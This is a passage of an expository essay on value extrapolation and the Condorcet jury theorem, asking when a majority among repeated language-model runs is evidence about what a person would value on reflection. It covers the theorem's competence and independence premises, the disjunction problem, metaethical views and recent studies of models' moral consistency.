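# Majority agreement among value-extrapolation runs as evidence: the Condorcet jury theorem with correlated votes

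## Value extrapolation, repeated runs and Condorcet's theorem

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would value if they knew more and reflected longer or better. People do a small version of it when they make a decision for a sick relative. AI safety researchers took it up because a powerful AI system that followed instructions to the letter could harm the people who gave them. Some proposed that such a system should instead act on what people would want on reflection. A machine can repeat the extrapolation as many times as its operators want. The runs will not always give the same answer, and a natural way to choose is to take the answer that most of them give.

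In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out conditions under which a majority of voters is more reliable than a single voter. Whether a majority among repeated runs of an AI model is evidence that the answer is correct depends largely on how closely the runs meet these strict conditions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave value extrapolation its best-known form in AI safety in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to describe what an extremely powerful AI ought to do, supposing that engineers could get it to do anything in particular. In his first example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His decision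 is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was, so giving him the box he asked for does not help him.

The boxes are an easy case because learning where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and along the way he would face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that has to predict where all that learning would take Fred. He warns that the name does not guarantee a good prediction, since it could also be given to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

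Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on the proposal, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person. The first is more factual knowledge. The second is more arguments considered. For example, someone who wants revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is more self-knowledge, as when a campaigner against green shoes sees a printout of his emotions and discovers that bitterness towards the people who wear them has been driving him.

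Yudkowsky's full proposal extrapolates the wishes of all humanity, and "coherent" means that the AI should act where those extrapolated wishes converge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however well informed, would object to being made into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would therefore prevent that outcome and leave pizza toppings alone. Yudkowsky also required less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic to predict, the AI was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

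Extrapolation may also have more than one stable endpoint. Suppose a woman values the feeling of heat in her mouth and has never learned that chilli and hot soup produce it in different ways. Once she learns this, she might value spiciness, or warmth, or both, or neither, and on reflection she could be content with any of these. In a later remark, which LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes without a date, Yudkowsky said the AI should keep good-enough options open and not make the choice itself when there are several "attractors" (stable states towards which reflection could lead). This restates his 2004 position that the system should leave options open wherever humanity's course was not yet predictable. But he thought that if several rival definitions of extrapolation proved self-consistent, any of them would do, provided that the resulting world was a good place to live.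 People still dispute whether human values converge at all, and LessWrong lists the possibility that they do not among the main problems with the idea.

### Why run an extrapolation more than once

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that worked from a detailed model of every person's mind. No such system exists, but a language model can attempt a rough version of value extrapolation. For example, it can try to predict whether Anna, who pays into a pension fund, would want the fund to sell its shares in arms manufacturers if she knew how those firms earned their money and had weighed the best arguments on each side. A *question* is a value issue of this kind, with its exact wording and answer options (here yes and no). The model receives a description of Anna and her present views, writes a few pages on what she would learn and how she would respond, and then answers yes or no. A *run*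 is one execution of this procedure, ending in one answer.

Runs of the same model on the same input can end differently, but only because of random sampling. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw may bring up the jobs at a nearby factory before the civilian casualties, and the later text builds on whatever came first.

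The order of the arguments is another source of variation. A person may come to trust one argument over another because she heard it first, or because of her mood that day, and critics of Yudkowsky's proposal have long cited this as a reason to doubt that reflection leads anyone to a single conclusion. An operator can test whether order matters by shuffling the arguments from run to run, so that the input varies as well as the sampling.

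Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for the unpredictability of an extrapolation. For example, you might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. He proposed working out the extrapolation under each outcome and measuring how far the results differ. He was not writing about language models, but spread is a good reason to run one repeatedly, because a single run cannot reveal it. If a hundred runs split 52 to 48, the answer from any one of them was close to a coin toss, whereas a split of 97 to 3 means that sampling hardly affected the answer.

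The runs can split for two reasons. Anna might really be able to end up on either side, in which case the split is a finding about her and Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open applies. Or it might be that her reflection would lead to one answer and some of the runs went wrong. Counting votes to find the correct answer makes sense only in the second case, and what could make an extrapolated value correct is a separate problem.

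A majority of runs also differs from a majority of people. Yudkowsky denied that coherence was a simple majority vote: a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. Arbital applies the point to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting them in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it should prevail. These rules combine the wishes of different people, and every run would apply whichever rule the designers had chosen. The vote among runs concerns only the result of that calculation. As an illustration, Yudkowsky suggested that an approximate extrapolation might give 99 percent confidence that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 percent of the population agreeing with some proposition. The 78 to 82 percent is the share of people who agree, and repeated runs could bear only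 on the 99 percent confidence in that estimate.

### The theorem

Condorcet had juries and assemblies in mind, but his mathematics applies to anything that votes. In the modern statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, there are two options and exactly one of them is correct. In terms of runs, the remaining conditions are these:

- There are n runs, and n is odd, so that no tie can occur.
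- Every run has the same chance p of being right, and p is above 1/2.
- The runs are independent: one run's being right gives no information about whether another is.

Under these conditions the chance that the majority is right increases with n and approaches 1 as n grows without limit.

The exact chance is easy to write down. Any particular pattern of k right runs and n − k wrong ones has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), because independence allows one to multiply the separate chances. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose which k runs are right. Adding up every case in which more than half are right gives the chance of a correct majority, M(n, p):

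M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), with k going from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If three independent runs are each right with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right when exactly two are right, with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, or when all three are, with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The total is 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single run.

To see why more runs help, add two to an odd number n. The two newcomers can change the result only if the existing vote stands at a margin of one. They rescue a wrong majority if the right answer was one vote short and both newcomers are right. They spoil a right majority if the right answer was one vote ahead and both newcomers are wrong. The two kinds of close vote differ by a single run, which is wrong in the first and right in the second, and once the common factors cancel, the chances of rescue and of spoiling stand in the ratio p to 1 − p. The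 net gain is

M(n + 2, p) − M(n, p) = C(n, (n − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1),

which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2.

By the law of large numbers, the share of right runs approaches p as n grows. Since p is greater than 1/2, the probability that a majority of runs are right tends to 1.

By the same argument, if p is below 1/2, the share of right runs settles below 1/2 as the number of runs grows, and the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Swapping "right" and "wrong" in the formula gives M(n, p) = 1 − M(n, 1 − p), so a majority of runs with p = 0.4 is wrong exactly as often as a majority of the same number of runs with p = 0.6 is right. If p is exactly 1/2, the majority does no better than a coin toss, however many runs there are.

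| Number of runs | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1,001 | below 0.001 | 0.74 | above 0.999 |

The table gives the chance that the majority is right. With p = 0.6, that chance is about 0.75 for 11 runs and 0.98 for 101 runs. With p = 0.4, the majority of 101 runs is right only about one time in fifty, so a single run would be better. The middle column shows the effect of a p only slightly above one half. If each run is right 51 percent of the time, it takes about 10,000 runs to match the accuracy of 101 runs at 60 percent, because near one half the number of runs required grows with the inverse square of the distance from it.

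### Two assumptions to check

The limit is suspiciously good. Few people would believe that ten thousand runs of a program barely more accurate than a coin flip could establish what Anna would want on reflection, with an error rate of one in fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the infallibility of huge groups as untenable, and adds that a theorem that implies it might count as an argument against its own premises. Assuming there is a correct answer, two premises need checking for runs of an AI model.

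The first is competence, the premise that p is above 1/2. The chance of being right depends on which questions one has in mind. *General competence*, p, is the chance that a run is right on a question drawn at random from some stated class, such as all yes-or-no questions about how people would want their savings invested. *Competence on a question*, written p_q, is the chance that a run of a given model is right on one particular question, such as Anna's. The first is the average of the second over the class, with each question weighted by its chance of being drawn:

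p = Σ P(q) × p_q, over all questions q in the class.

Two models with the same general competence can differ widely on individual questions. One might have p_q = 0.6 on every question in the class, while another has p_q = 0.8 on two thirds of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, which also averages 0.6. When an operator runs a model 101 times on Anna's question, every vote is on that one question, and a good record over the class does not guarantee that p_q is above 1/2 for hers.

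The second premise is independence. Runs of one model are not independent just because they do not read one another's output. They share their weights (the numbers set by training), their training data and usually their prompt, and any of these can push many runs towards the same mistake. In the extreme case where every run repeated the first run's answer, a majority of 101 runs with p = 0.6 would be right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single run, compared with 98 percent if the runs were independent.

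## Whether an extrapolated value can be correct, and whether a run is likely to find it

Condorcet's theorem is about votes for a correct answer. In a criminal trial, it is clear what makes a verdict correct, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jurors decide. Anna's pension is a harder case. Suppose that 70 out of 100 runs answer that on reflection she would want the fund to sell its shares in arms manufacturers. Before an operator can ask whether those 70 runs are likely to be right, they need to decide what would make that answer right.

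The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that whatever makes an answer correct not depend on how many people vote, how they deliberate or how their votes are combined. It may be a fact of logic, observation or value. The encyclopedia also notes that the question may be ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the same vote could be right about one and wrong about the other. "What would Anna value on reflection?" is ambiguous in the same way, and a "correct" answer to it can mean at least three things.

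### Three meanings of "correct"

One possibility is that there is a moral truth about whether people may profit from the arms trade, which holds whatever Anna or anyone else believes. Philosophers call this view moral realism. If it is right, extrapolation is a way of looking for that truth, assuming that knowledge and reflection bring people closer to it. A run is then correct if it returns the true answer, even if the real Anna would be too stubborn to reach it.

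Another is that the correct answer is what Anna herself would conclude at the end of an ideal process, described before any runs take place. The process might be three months of reading about the arms trade, conversations with an advocate for each side, and a week to think it over. The runs then try to predict her conclusion. LessWrong's entry on extrapolated volition as a moral theory goes further and identifies what is right with the outcome of such a process. For each person at a given moment, "right" refers to a fixed result that nobody can compute exactly, much as a very long sum has an answer before anyone works it out. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because the word would still refer to the extrapolation of your mind before the pill. An approximate extrapolation can still be informative. If a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI told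 you that after some thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them.

The remaining possibility is that the correct answer is whatever this procedure most often returns, its *modal answer*. If the model would answer "sell" in 51 percent of an unlimited number of runs, then "sell" is correct. The majority in a batch can then be wrong only through sampling error, though a batch of 101 runs would still favor "keep" about 42 percent of the time. On a question with two options, p_q can never fall below 1/2, because the correct option is by definition the more likely one. The theorem then shows only that a large sample is more likely than a small one to reveal the most common answer, and it provides no information about Anna. By this definition, a model that habitually opposes every sale of shares would be right to oppose this one,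 and a model with the opposite habit would be right to favor it.

Political theory has a version of this position. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) contrast epistemic democrats, who think there is a right outcome for voters to find, with procedural democrats, who think an outcome is right because the proper procedure produced it. The procedural view has some appeal in politics, because citizens have a claim to a say and a fair count respects that claim. Few people would think a hundred samples from one model have a claim to a say in Anna's pension. She might agree in advance to accept the majority answer, as people agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. That would settle the matter, but the majority would be evidence only of the model's tendencies.

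The definition of "correct" matters when the operator interprets a split vote. Goodin observes that if 60 percent of voters in a large electorate support a proposition and the theorem's assumptions hold, their average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and one still has to decide which. If "correct" means the modal answer, competence is always 0.60. If it means the moral truth or the outcome of an ideal process, competence could be either, and the operator needs a reason from outside the vote to believe it is 0.60.

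### Whether an ideal process picks out one answer

An operator who wants to learn something about Anna will probably choose the ideal process, since that is what value extrapolation promises. The result then depends on how that process is described. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any one description has a special claim to be the right one. He is discussing the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it, such as caring about it or endorsing it, after some idealization procedure.

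He compares people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its code. One could give the robot any amount of knowledge, then read the slot to check that its values had not changed. People instead have a jumble of beliefs, habits and desires, which idealization has to turn into a coherent set of values. On this view, the result determines what the person's values are, so there are no separate values to check it against.

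The most natural way to extrapolate a person's values is to give the person full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that knows everything, which might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, full of tiny mirrored machines running computations that it cannot explain to him and that are probably not conscious. It tells him that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake, and he cannot tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Full information also would not settle conflicts between values. A person who cares about both loyalty and fairness could know every fact and still have to choose between them.

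Arguments and experiences can also change people without improving them. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Reading it might be a kind of brainwashing, or it might show her something she had missed. After reading it, she would believe it had shown her something.

Anna could choose the process herself, but she may be as torn about methods of reflection as she is about arms shares. If her present preferences about the process are final, she cannot be mistaken about them, yet people do sometimes abandon a method of reflection because it would make them lose something they cherish. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, since that self is a product of the process. The test is also too easy to pass, because someone whom a hypnotist had converted to valuing paperclips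 would approve of the hypnosis. Any process that stops also needs a reason to stop where it does. If the right answer is whatever ten copies of Anna would agree on after a thousand years of thought, it is unclear why it should not be a hundred copies.

Carlsmith allows that many different processes might end in the same place, or at least agree on some things. For example, few of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to producing helium. But where the processes disagree, he thinks people have to take responsibility for deciding which ones to trust, and cannot leave the decision to a hypothetical self.

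Carlsmith denies that any extrapolation process is privileged, but a chosen process can still have a result, and voting can still provide evidence about that result. Constructivists about morality hold that people make moral facts, for example through agreement or shared practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such facts are suitable for jury theorems as long as the construction came before the decision. Similarly, once Anna settled on a process, or the fund's rules laid one down, there would be a fact about where that process leads. A majority of runs could therefore be evidence that three months of study would turn Anna against the arms shares, but not that three months of study was the right process to ask about.

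The chosen process must also give a definite answer. If Anna's conclusion depends on the order in which she meets the arguments, the operator has to add a rule, for example that the correct answer is the one she would reach most often if she could go through the three months many times. This resembles taking the most common answer among the runs, but it counts Anna's conclusions rather than the model's, so the runs' most common answer can still be wrong.

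### How the wording of a question decides competence

Even when the correct answer is fixed, the chance that a run finds it depends on how the operator words the question. Suppose the fund can sell the arms shares (A), keep them and press the companies to stop supplying dictatorships (B), or keep them and do nothing (C). Suppose also that A is correct and that runs choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expected share of votes is below half for every option, so the operator takes the option with the most votes (a plurality).

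List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality votes among more than two options. They assume that votes are independent, that the probability of choosing a given option is the same for every voter, and that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. They prove that the correct option is then more likely than any other to win the plurality, and that its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

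The proof that A is the likeliest winner works by pairing off results. The chance that n runs divide into a votes for A, b for B and c for C is

n! / (a! b! c!) × p_A^a × p_B^b × p_C^c.

Swapping the votes of A and B in any result where A wins gives a result where B wins. The factorials are the same for both results, so the first is more probable by a factor of (p_A / p_B)^(a − b), which is greater than 1 because p_A is greater than p_B and a is greater than b. For example, a result of 45 votes for A, 33 for B and 23 for C is (0.40 / 0.35)^12, or about five, times as likely as one with 33 for A, 45 for B and 23 for C. Every win for B can be paired in this way with a more probable win for A, so A is more likely to win than B. The same argument shows that A is more likely to win than C. As the number of runs grows, the vote shares approach 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the probability that A wins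 approaches 1.

The correct option can be the most likely winner and still have a less than even chance of winning. For these numbers, List and Goodin calculated that the chance of the correct option coming first without a tie is 0.41 with 11 voters, 0.69 with 101 and 0.97 with 1,001. With three options, a run does better than random if its chance of choosing the correct one is above 1/3, but that is enough on its own only if the errors are spread evenly between the other two. If the chances were 0.36 for A, the correct option, 0.40 for B and 0.24 for C, a run would do better than random, but a large vote would almost always choose B.

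Now suppose that the operator asks the same runs "A or not A?" and that every run that would have chosen B or C answers "not A". Each run still has a 0.40 chance of being right, but the wrong votes are no longer split between B and C, so the majority of 101 runs rejects the correct answer 98 percent of the time. The operator has made the question misleading, in that most runs now give the same wrong answer, without changing anything about Anna or the model.

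| Question put to the runs | Correct answer | Chance that one run is right | Chance that the vote of 101 runs is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C? | A | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| A or not A? | A | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A or B? | A | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| A or C? | A | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| C or not C? | not C | 0.75 | above 0.999 |

Where a question leaves out an option, the table is based on the assumption that runs which would have chosen it split between the other two in proportion to each one's chance of being chosen. List and Goodin make the same assumption when they work out how their voters would rank the options. A single run's competence ranges from 0.40 to 0.75 depending on the question, even though the runs' behaviour is the same throughout. An operator who asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three options would most likely get a majority of no votes on all three, although one of the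 options is correct.

The political philosopher David Estlund called this the disjunction problem. "Not A" is a disjunction, a statement that is true if any of several others is true (here, B or C). It is unreasonable to expect voters to be better than even on every yes-or-no question, because whoever words the question can always put many options on one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which a panel of climate experts must decide whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. If it will, the evidence probably fits 2.2 and 2.4 degrees equally well, so most of the experts will wrongly say no. Their general competence is still high, because so specific a claim is seldom true, and nearly all of them will correctly say no when it is false. With twenty options for the pension fund, a run that answered "no" to every question of the form "Is it this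 one?" would be right 19 times out of 20 without ever identifying what Anna would want.

Language models seem to have a bias that makes this worse. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave realistic moral dilemmas to several models and to samples of people. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they were more inclined to endorse doing nothing over acting. Unlike the people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a dilemma. Suppose that each run of such a model answers "no" with chance 0.6, whether the operator asks if Anna would want to sell the shares or if she would want to keep them. A majority of 101 runs will reject selling 98 percent of the time, and it will reject keeping just as often. If she would want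 one or the other, one of those majorities is wrong.

Other kinds of rewording change models' verdicts less often. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, wrote two equivalent versions of ten moral scenarios and gave them to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model gave the same verdict to both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to measure a rate with any precision. The test also compares only yes-or-no verdicts, so a model that said "no" to everything would have a perfect score.

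### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund mentions two common doubts about the idea that democracy finds good answers. Some people wonder whether political questions have correct answers, and others ask why ordinary voters would be good at finding them if they exist. Both questions can also be asked about value-extrapolation runs. What would make a run better than chance depends on what "correct" means.

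If "correct" means morally true, a language model has to learn what is correct almost entirely from human writing and the judgments of the people who trained it. A run could beat chance if human moral beliefs follow the truth to some extent and training has preserved this, or if the model can reason its way past the errors in what it learned. Either way, one needs some reason to believe that thinking about ethics leads towards the truth.

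One possible reason is that people who think hard about ethics tend to agree. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that deep disagreement under these conditions would be a serious reason to doubt that anyone could recognise moral truths. He also argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles. The traditions are Kant's ethics, contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (which looks for the rules that would have the best results). He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. If people reach the same principles by separate routes, that is some evidence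 that the principles are correct.

Bernard Williams suggested in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that when scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer describes how things are. But people might agree about ethics because they have the same needs, or because one powerful culture has absorbed the others. Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the truth helps to explain it.

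A hundred runs of one model are open to this objection because their shared weights would explain their agreement whether or not the answer was true. The objection may also apply to models from different companies, although their agreement looks like stronger evidence. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put seven questions about ethics and five classic dilemmas to eight models from eight developers. One dilemma was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The researchers judged the answers broadly convergent, with a common emphasis on fairness, context and preventing harm, although the models differed in how readily they reached a decision and in how they weighed rules against outcomes. They scored no answer as correct, because such dilemmas rarely have an uncontested solution. They tentatively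 attribute the models' caution and concern about harm to later training by the companies, and their knowledge of philosophy to the human writing they first learned from. If so, Williams's point applies to the eight models as well, since the companies drew on much the same writing and trained for similar behaviour.

Sharon Street went further in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, almost everyone thinks they have special reason to look after their own children, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. A realist has to explain how this influence is related to moral truth. If it is unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values had ended up close to the truth. If it is related, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors did better because they could perceive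 moral truths. Street thinks biology has a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children did feed them, and the children survived whether or not the feeling was true. She concluded that truths about value depend on the attitudes people already have. Anyone who agrees with her should take "correct" to mean the outcome of an ideal process and give up on independent moral truth.

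Some realists argue that people can reason their way out of the values evolution gave them. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured the belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a relative's, yet many people who study ethics come to accept something like it. Street had anticipated this reply, arguing that reasoning about values means testing some of them against others, and that evolution has influenced all of them. David Enoch replied instead that evolved values could match the moral truth without anyone having to perceive moral facts. If survival is generally good, then creatures that evolved to value survival will have roughly the right values. But this reply starts from the claim that survival is good, which is the kind of moral belief Street called into question.

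One can make Street's argument about models by replacing evolution with training. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and a model can learn to give approved answers whether or not they are true. If reasoning can escape such pressures, the most persuasive runs would be those whose reasoning leads to a conclusion the raters would have disliked, though a faulty run could end there too. Nobody can measure how often a model finds the moral truth, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. One can check whether the model agrees with people on questions where almost everyone agrees, such as whether torturing people for fun is wrong, but those questions don't require repeated runs.

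### Predicting where reflection leads

If "correct" means the outcome of an ideal process that someone has chosen, a run beats chance by predicting that outcome well. The model needs to know how people respond to facts and arguments, and enough about Anna. Researchers could test this, at least for short processes, by describing volunteers to the model, putting the volunteers through the three months of study, and comparing their conclusions with the model's answers. This would estimate general competence for that class of people and questions. No such test is possible for a process that would take a thousand years, and it is doubtful whether success on a short process would carry over.

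A good score might also mean less than it seems, because a model can get one without using any information about individual volunteers. If 80 of 100 volunteers end up opposed to the arms shares, a model that answers "sell" for everyone will be right 80 percent of the time. If Anna resembles the other 20, every run of that model will be wrong about her.

The model's information also limits how likely a run is to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an ideal interpretation of all the evidence available to a group can be wrong, because the evidence may not settle the truth. A one-page description of Anna might fit both a woman who would change her mind after hearing from a refugee and a woman who would not. Even a perfect reasoner could then only guess, and repeating the guess would not tell the operator any more about her.

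### Tests of models' moral answers

Recent studies of models' moral answers have mostly measured whether a model gives the same answer after a change that shouldn't matter, rather than whether the answer is correct. If a model gives opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, assuming the question has a correct answer, so inconsistency limits how accurate the model can be. But a model that gives the same answer twice may be wrong both times.

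Madur tested whether models' moral verdicts change when they use a "thinking" mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. This is somewhat like extrapolation. Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios, including the paraphrased ones, and put each to the five models three times with thinking and three times with little or none. The majority verdict changed on 9 percent of scenarios for Qwen3.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Since two different verdicts on a scenario can't both be correct, the two modes of Qwen3.5 can't average more than about 95 percent accuracy. Their actual accuracy is probably lower, but Madur had no correct answers to measure it against. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or fragments of words) on its reasoning and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so we can't tell whether Claude's verdicts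 were steadier or it had just reflected less.

Without thinking, the models all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, many of which philosophers also dispute, agreement was close to chance. Of the ten possible pairs among five models, an average of 5.4 agreed, which means that most splits were four against one and the rest three against two. The models' average accuracy on those scenarios was therefore between about 26 percent, if the majority was always wrong, and about 74 percent, if it was always right. With thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose to 6.7. Madur treats this rise as suggestive because it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study. Even if the rise is real, it would show only that the models moved closer to one another, which could have been towards the truth or towards an error they all learned in training.

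Repeated answers also varied little in Madur's data. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, and within a mode its three verdicts differed on between 0 and 7 scenarios out of 100. For three of the five models, Madur had switched off most of the random sampling, which would account for much of this consistency.

Coherence is a stricter test than stability because it compares answers to different but related questions. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used 100 "ladders", each a series of seven versions of one outcome that improves in a single respect. For example, a treatment might ease a disease slightly on one rung and cure it on a higher one. Models chose 20 times between each rung and each of 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers the treatment that eases the disease to some other outcome should also prefer the cure to it, so its preference for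 the ladder's outcome should never weaken as that outcome improves. Without reasoning, 25 percent of comparisons passed this test for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54 percent for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini and 41 percent for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58, 74 and 59 percent.

The test is harsh, since a model can fail a whole comparison by choosing the better version 9 times out of 20 after choosing a slightly worse one 10 times. The researchers also relied partly on another model, GPT-5.5, to confirm that each rung improved on the one below. Still, the failures are better evidence about truth than Madur's changed verdicts, because the study shows where the mistake lies. It is hard to think of a moral truth, or a sensible process of reflection, that would make a cure worth less than partial relief from the same disease. Reasoning removed many of these errors, which is some evidence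 that it helps with competence. But a perfectly coherent set of values could still be wrong, or could be somebody else's rather than Anna's.

Reasoning may also fail to influence the answer it is supposed to support. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) gave four models situations in which someone wanted advice. The models first stated which of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, the advice should encourage or discourage. They then wrote the advice, once directly and once after four steps of explicit reasoning, and a separate model labelled the values in the text. The researchers scored the match between stated values and advice from 0 to 1, where random labels would score about 0.30. Reasoning lowered the score for GPT-4o (0.45 to 0.42), Llama 3.1 8B (0.48 to 0.43) and Qwen3-8B (0.44 to 0.40), and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash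 (0.48 to 0.50).

Those are small changes in models that, apart from Gemini, were well behind the best of 2026. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because it treats advice that omits a value as neutral on that value. A model that says it would encourage tradition and then gives brief, sensible advice without mentioning it loses points. Such a mismatch does not prove that either the stated values or the advice is wrong, so the study is evidence about consistency, not truth. The mismatch still matters for counting votes among runs. The operator of Anna's extrapolation could ask each run for her values, for a yes or no about the shares, or for a letter advising the fund, and the majority might depend on which of these counted as the vote.

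## What a majority of runs from one model converges to

If an operator runs a model 101 times on Anna's question, the runs can go wrong together even though none of them reads another's output. How accurate their majority can become depends on what makes their errors correlated.

### Why runs that never communicate go wrong together

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. It keeps the economists apart so that they cannot influence one another, but their forecasts may still be wrong for the same reasons. They all read the same figures, which might make the banks look healthier than they are, and they may interpret those figures with the same faulty theory. Even the weather could make all their forecasts worse, by giving the whole panel a headache.

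Dietrich and Spiekermann call such influences common causes. They rely on a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in 1956. If things that do not affect one another are still correlated, common causes explain the correlation, and it disappears when those causes are held fixed.

The common causes of votes from one model's runs are the weights, the training data and the prompt. If the prompt's description of Anna omits that her brother is a soldier, all 101 runs reason without that fact. If training has given the model a tendency to answer "no", all 101 runs have it. The description and the tendency each shift all the runs the same way, but only the description is evidence about Anna.

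Some causes also affect only one juror, such as sleeping badly or not listening when the witness spoke. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, calls these private causes. Once everything the jurors have in common is fixed, only private causes can make them disagree. By default, a run's only private cause is its own sequence of random draws, but an operator can add others. For example, the order of the arguments becomes a private cause if the operator shuffles them afresh for each run, but it is another common cause if every run uses the same shuffled order.

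Dietrich gives an example of how common causes undermine independence. Suppose we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters chose the wrong answer. Something probably misled them, and it probably misled the remaining voter too. Likewise, if an operator thinks a model is right 62 percent of the time but learns that 99 of its runs on a question were wrong, the operator should put the next run's chance of being right below 62 percent.

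An operator who had known from the start that the model gets this question wrong 99 times in 100 would have learned nothing from those failures. Once the model and the question are fixed, the runs are independent, because each makes its own random draws. They are correlated only for someone who does not know how often the model answers the question correctly. Dietrich thinks many disputes about independence arose because some authors had a particular decision in mind and others a whole class of decisions.

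### A coin chosen at random

Runs on the same input are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a sequence of right and wrong answers doesn't depend on their order. For example, the chance that runs 1 and 3 are right and run 2 is wrong equals the chance that runs 2 and 3 are right and run 1 is wrong. Exchangeability is a much weaker condition than independence, since even a hundred runs that always gave the same answer would be exchangeable.

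Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved that any endless sequence of exchangeable right-or-wrong outcomes has a simple structure. It behaves as if someone had picked one coin at random from a collection of biased coins and then tossed that coin for every outcome. If F is the distribution of the biases x in the collection, the chance that exactly k of n outcomes are right is

P(k right) = C(n, k) ∫ x^k (1 − x)^(n − k) dF(x), with x going from 0 to 1.

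Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, credit Krishna Ladha with first applying this theorem to juries, in 1993. In a trial, they suggest, one can think of the coin's bias as the public information about the defendant. For runs of a model one can be more exact. Picking a coin corresponds to drawing a question from the class, and the bias of the coin is p_q, which depends only on the model and the question. Each run is a toss. With a finite class of questions, the integral becomes a sum:

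P(k right) = Σ P(q) × C(n, k) × p_q^k (1 − p_q)^(n − k), over all questions q in the class.

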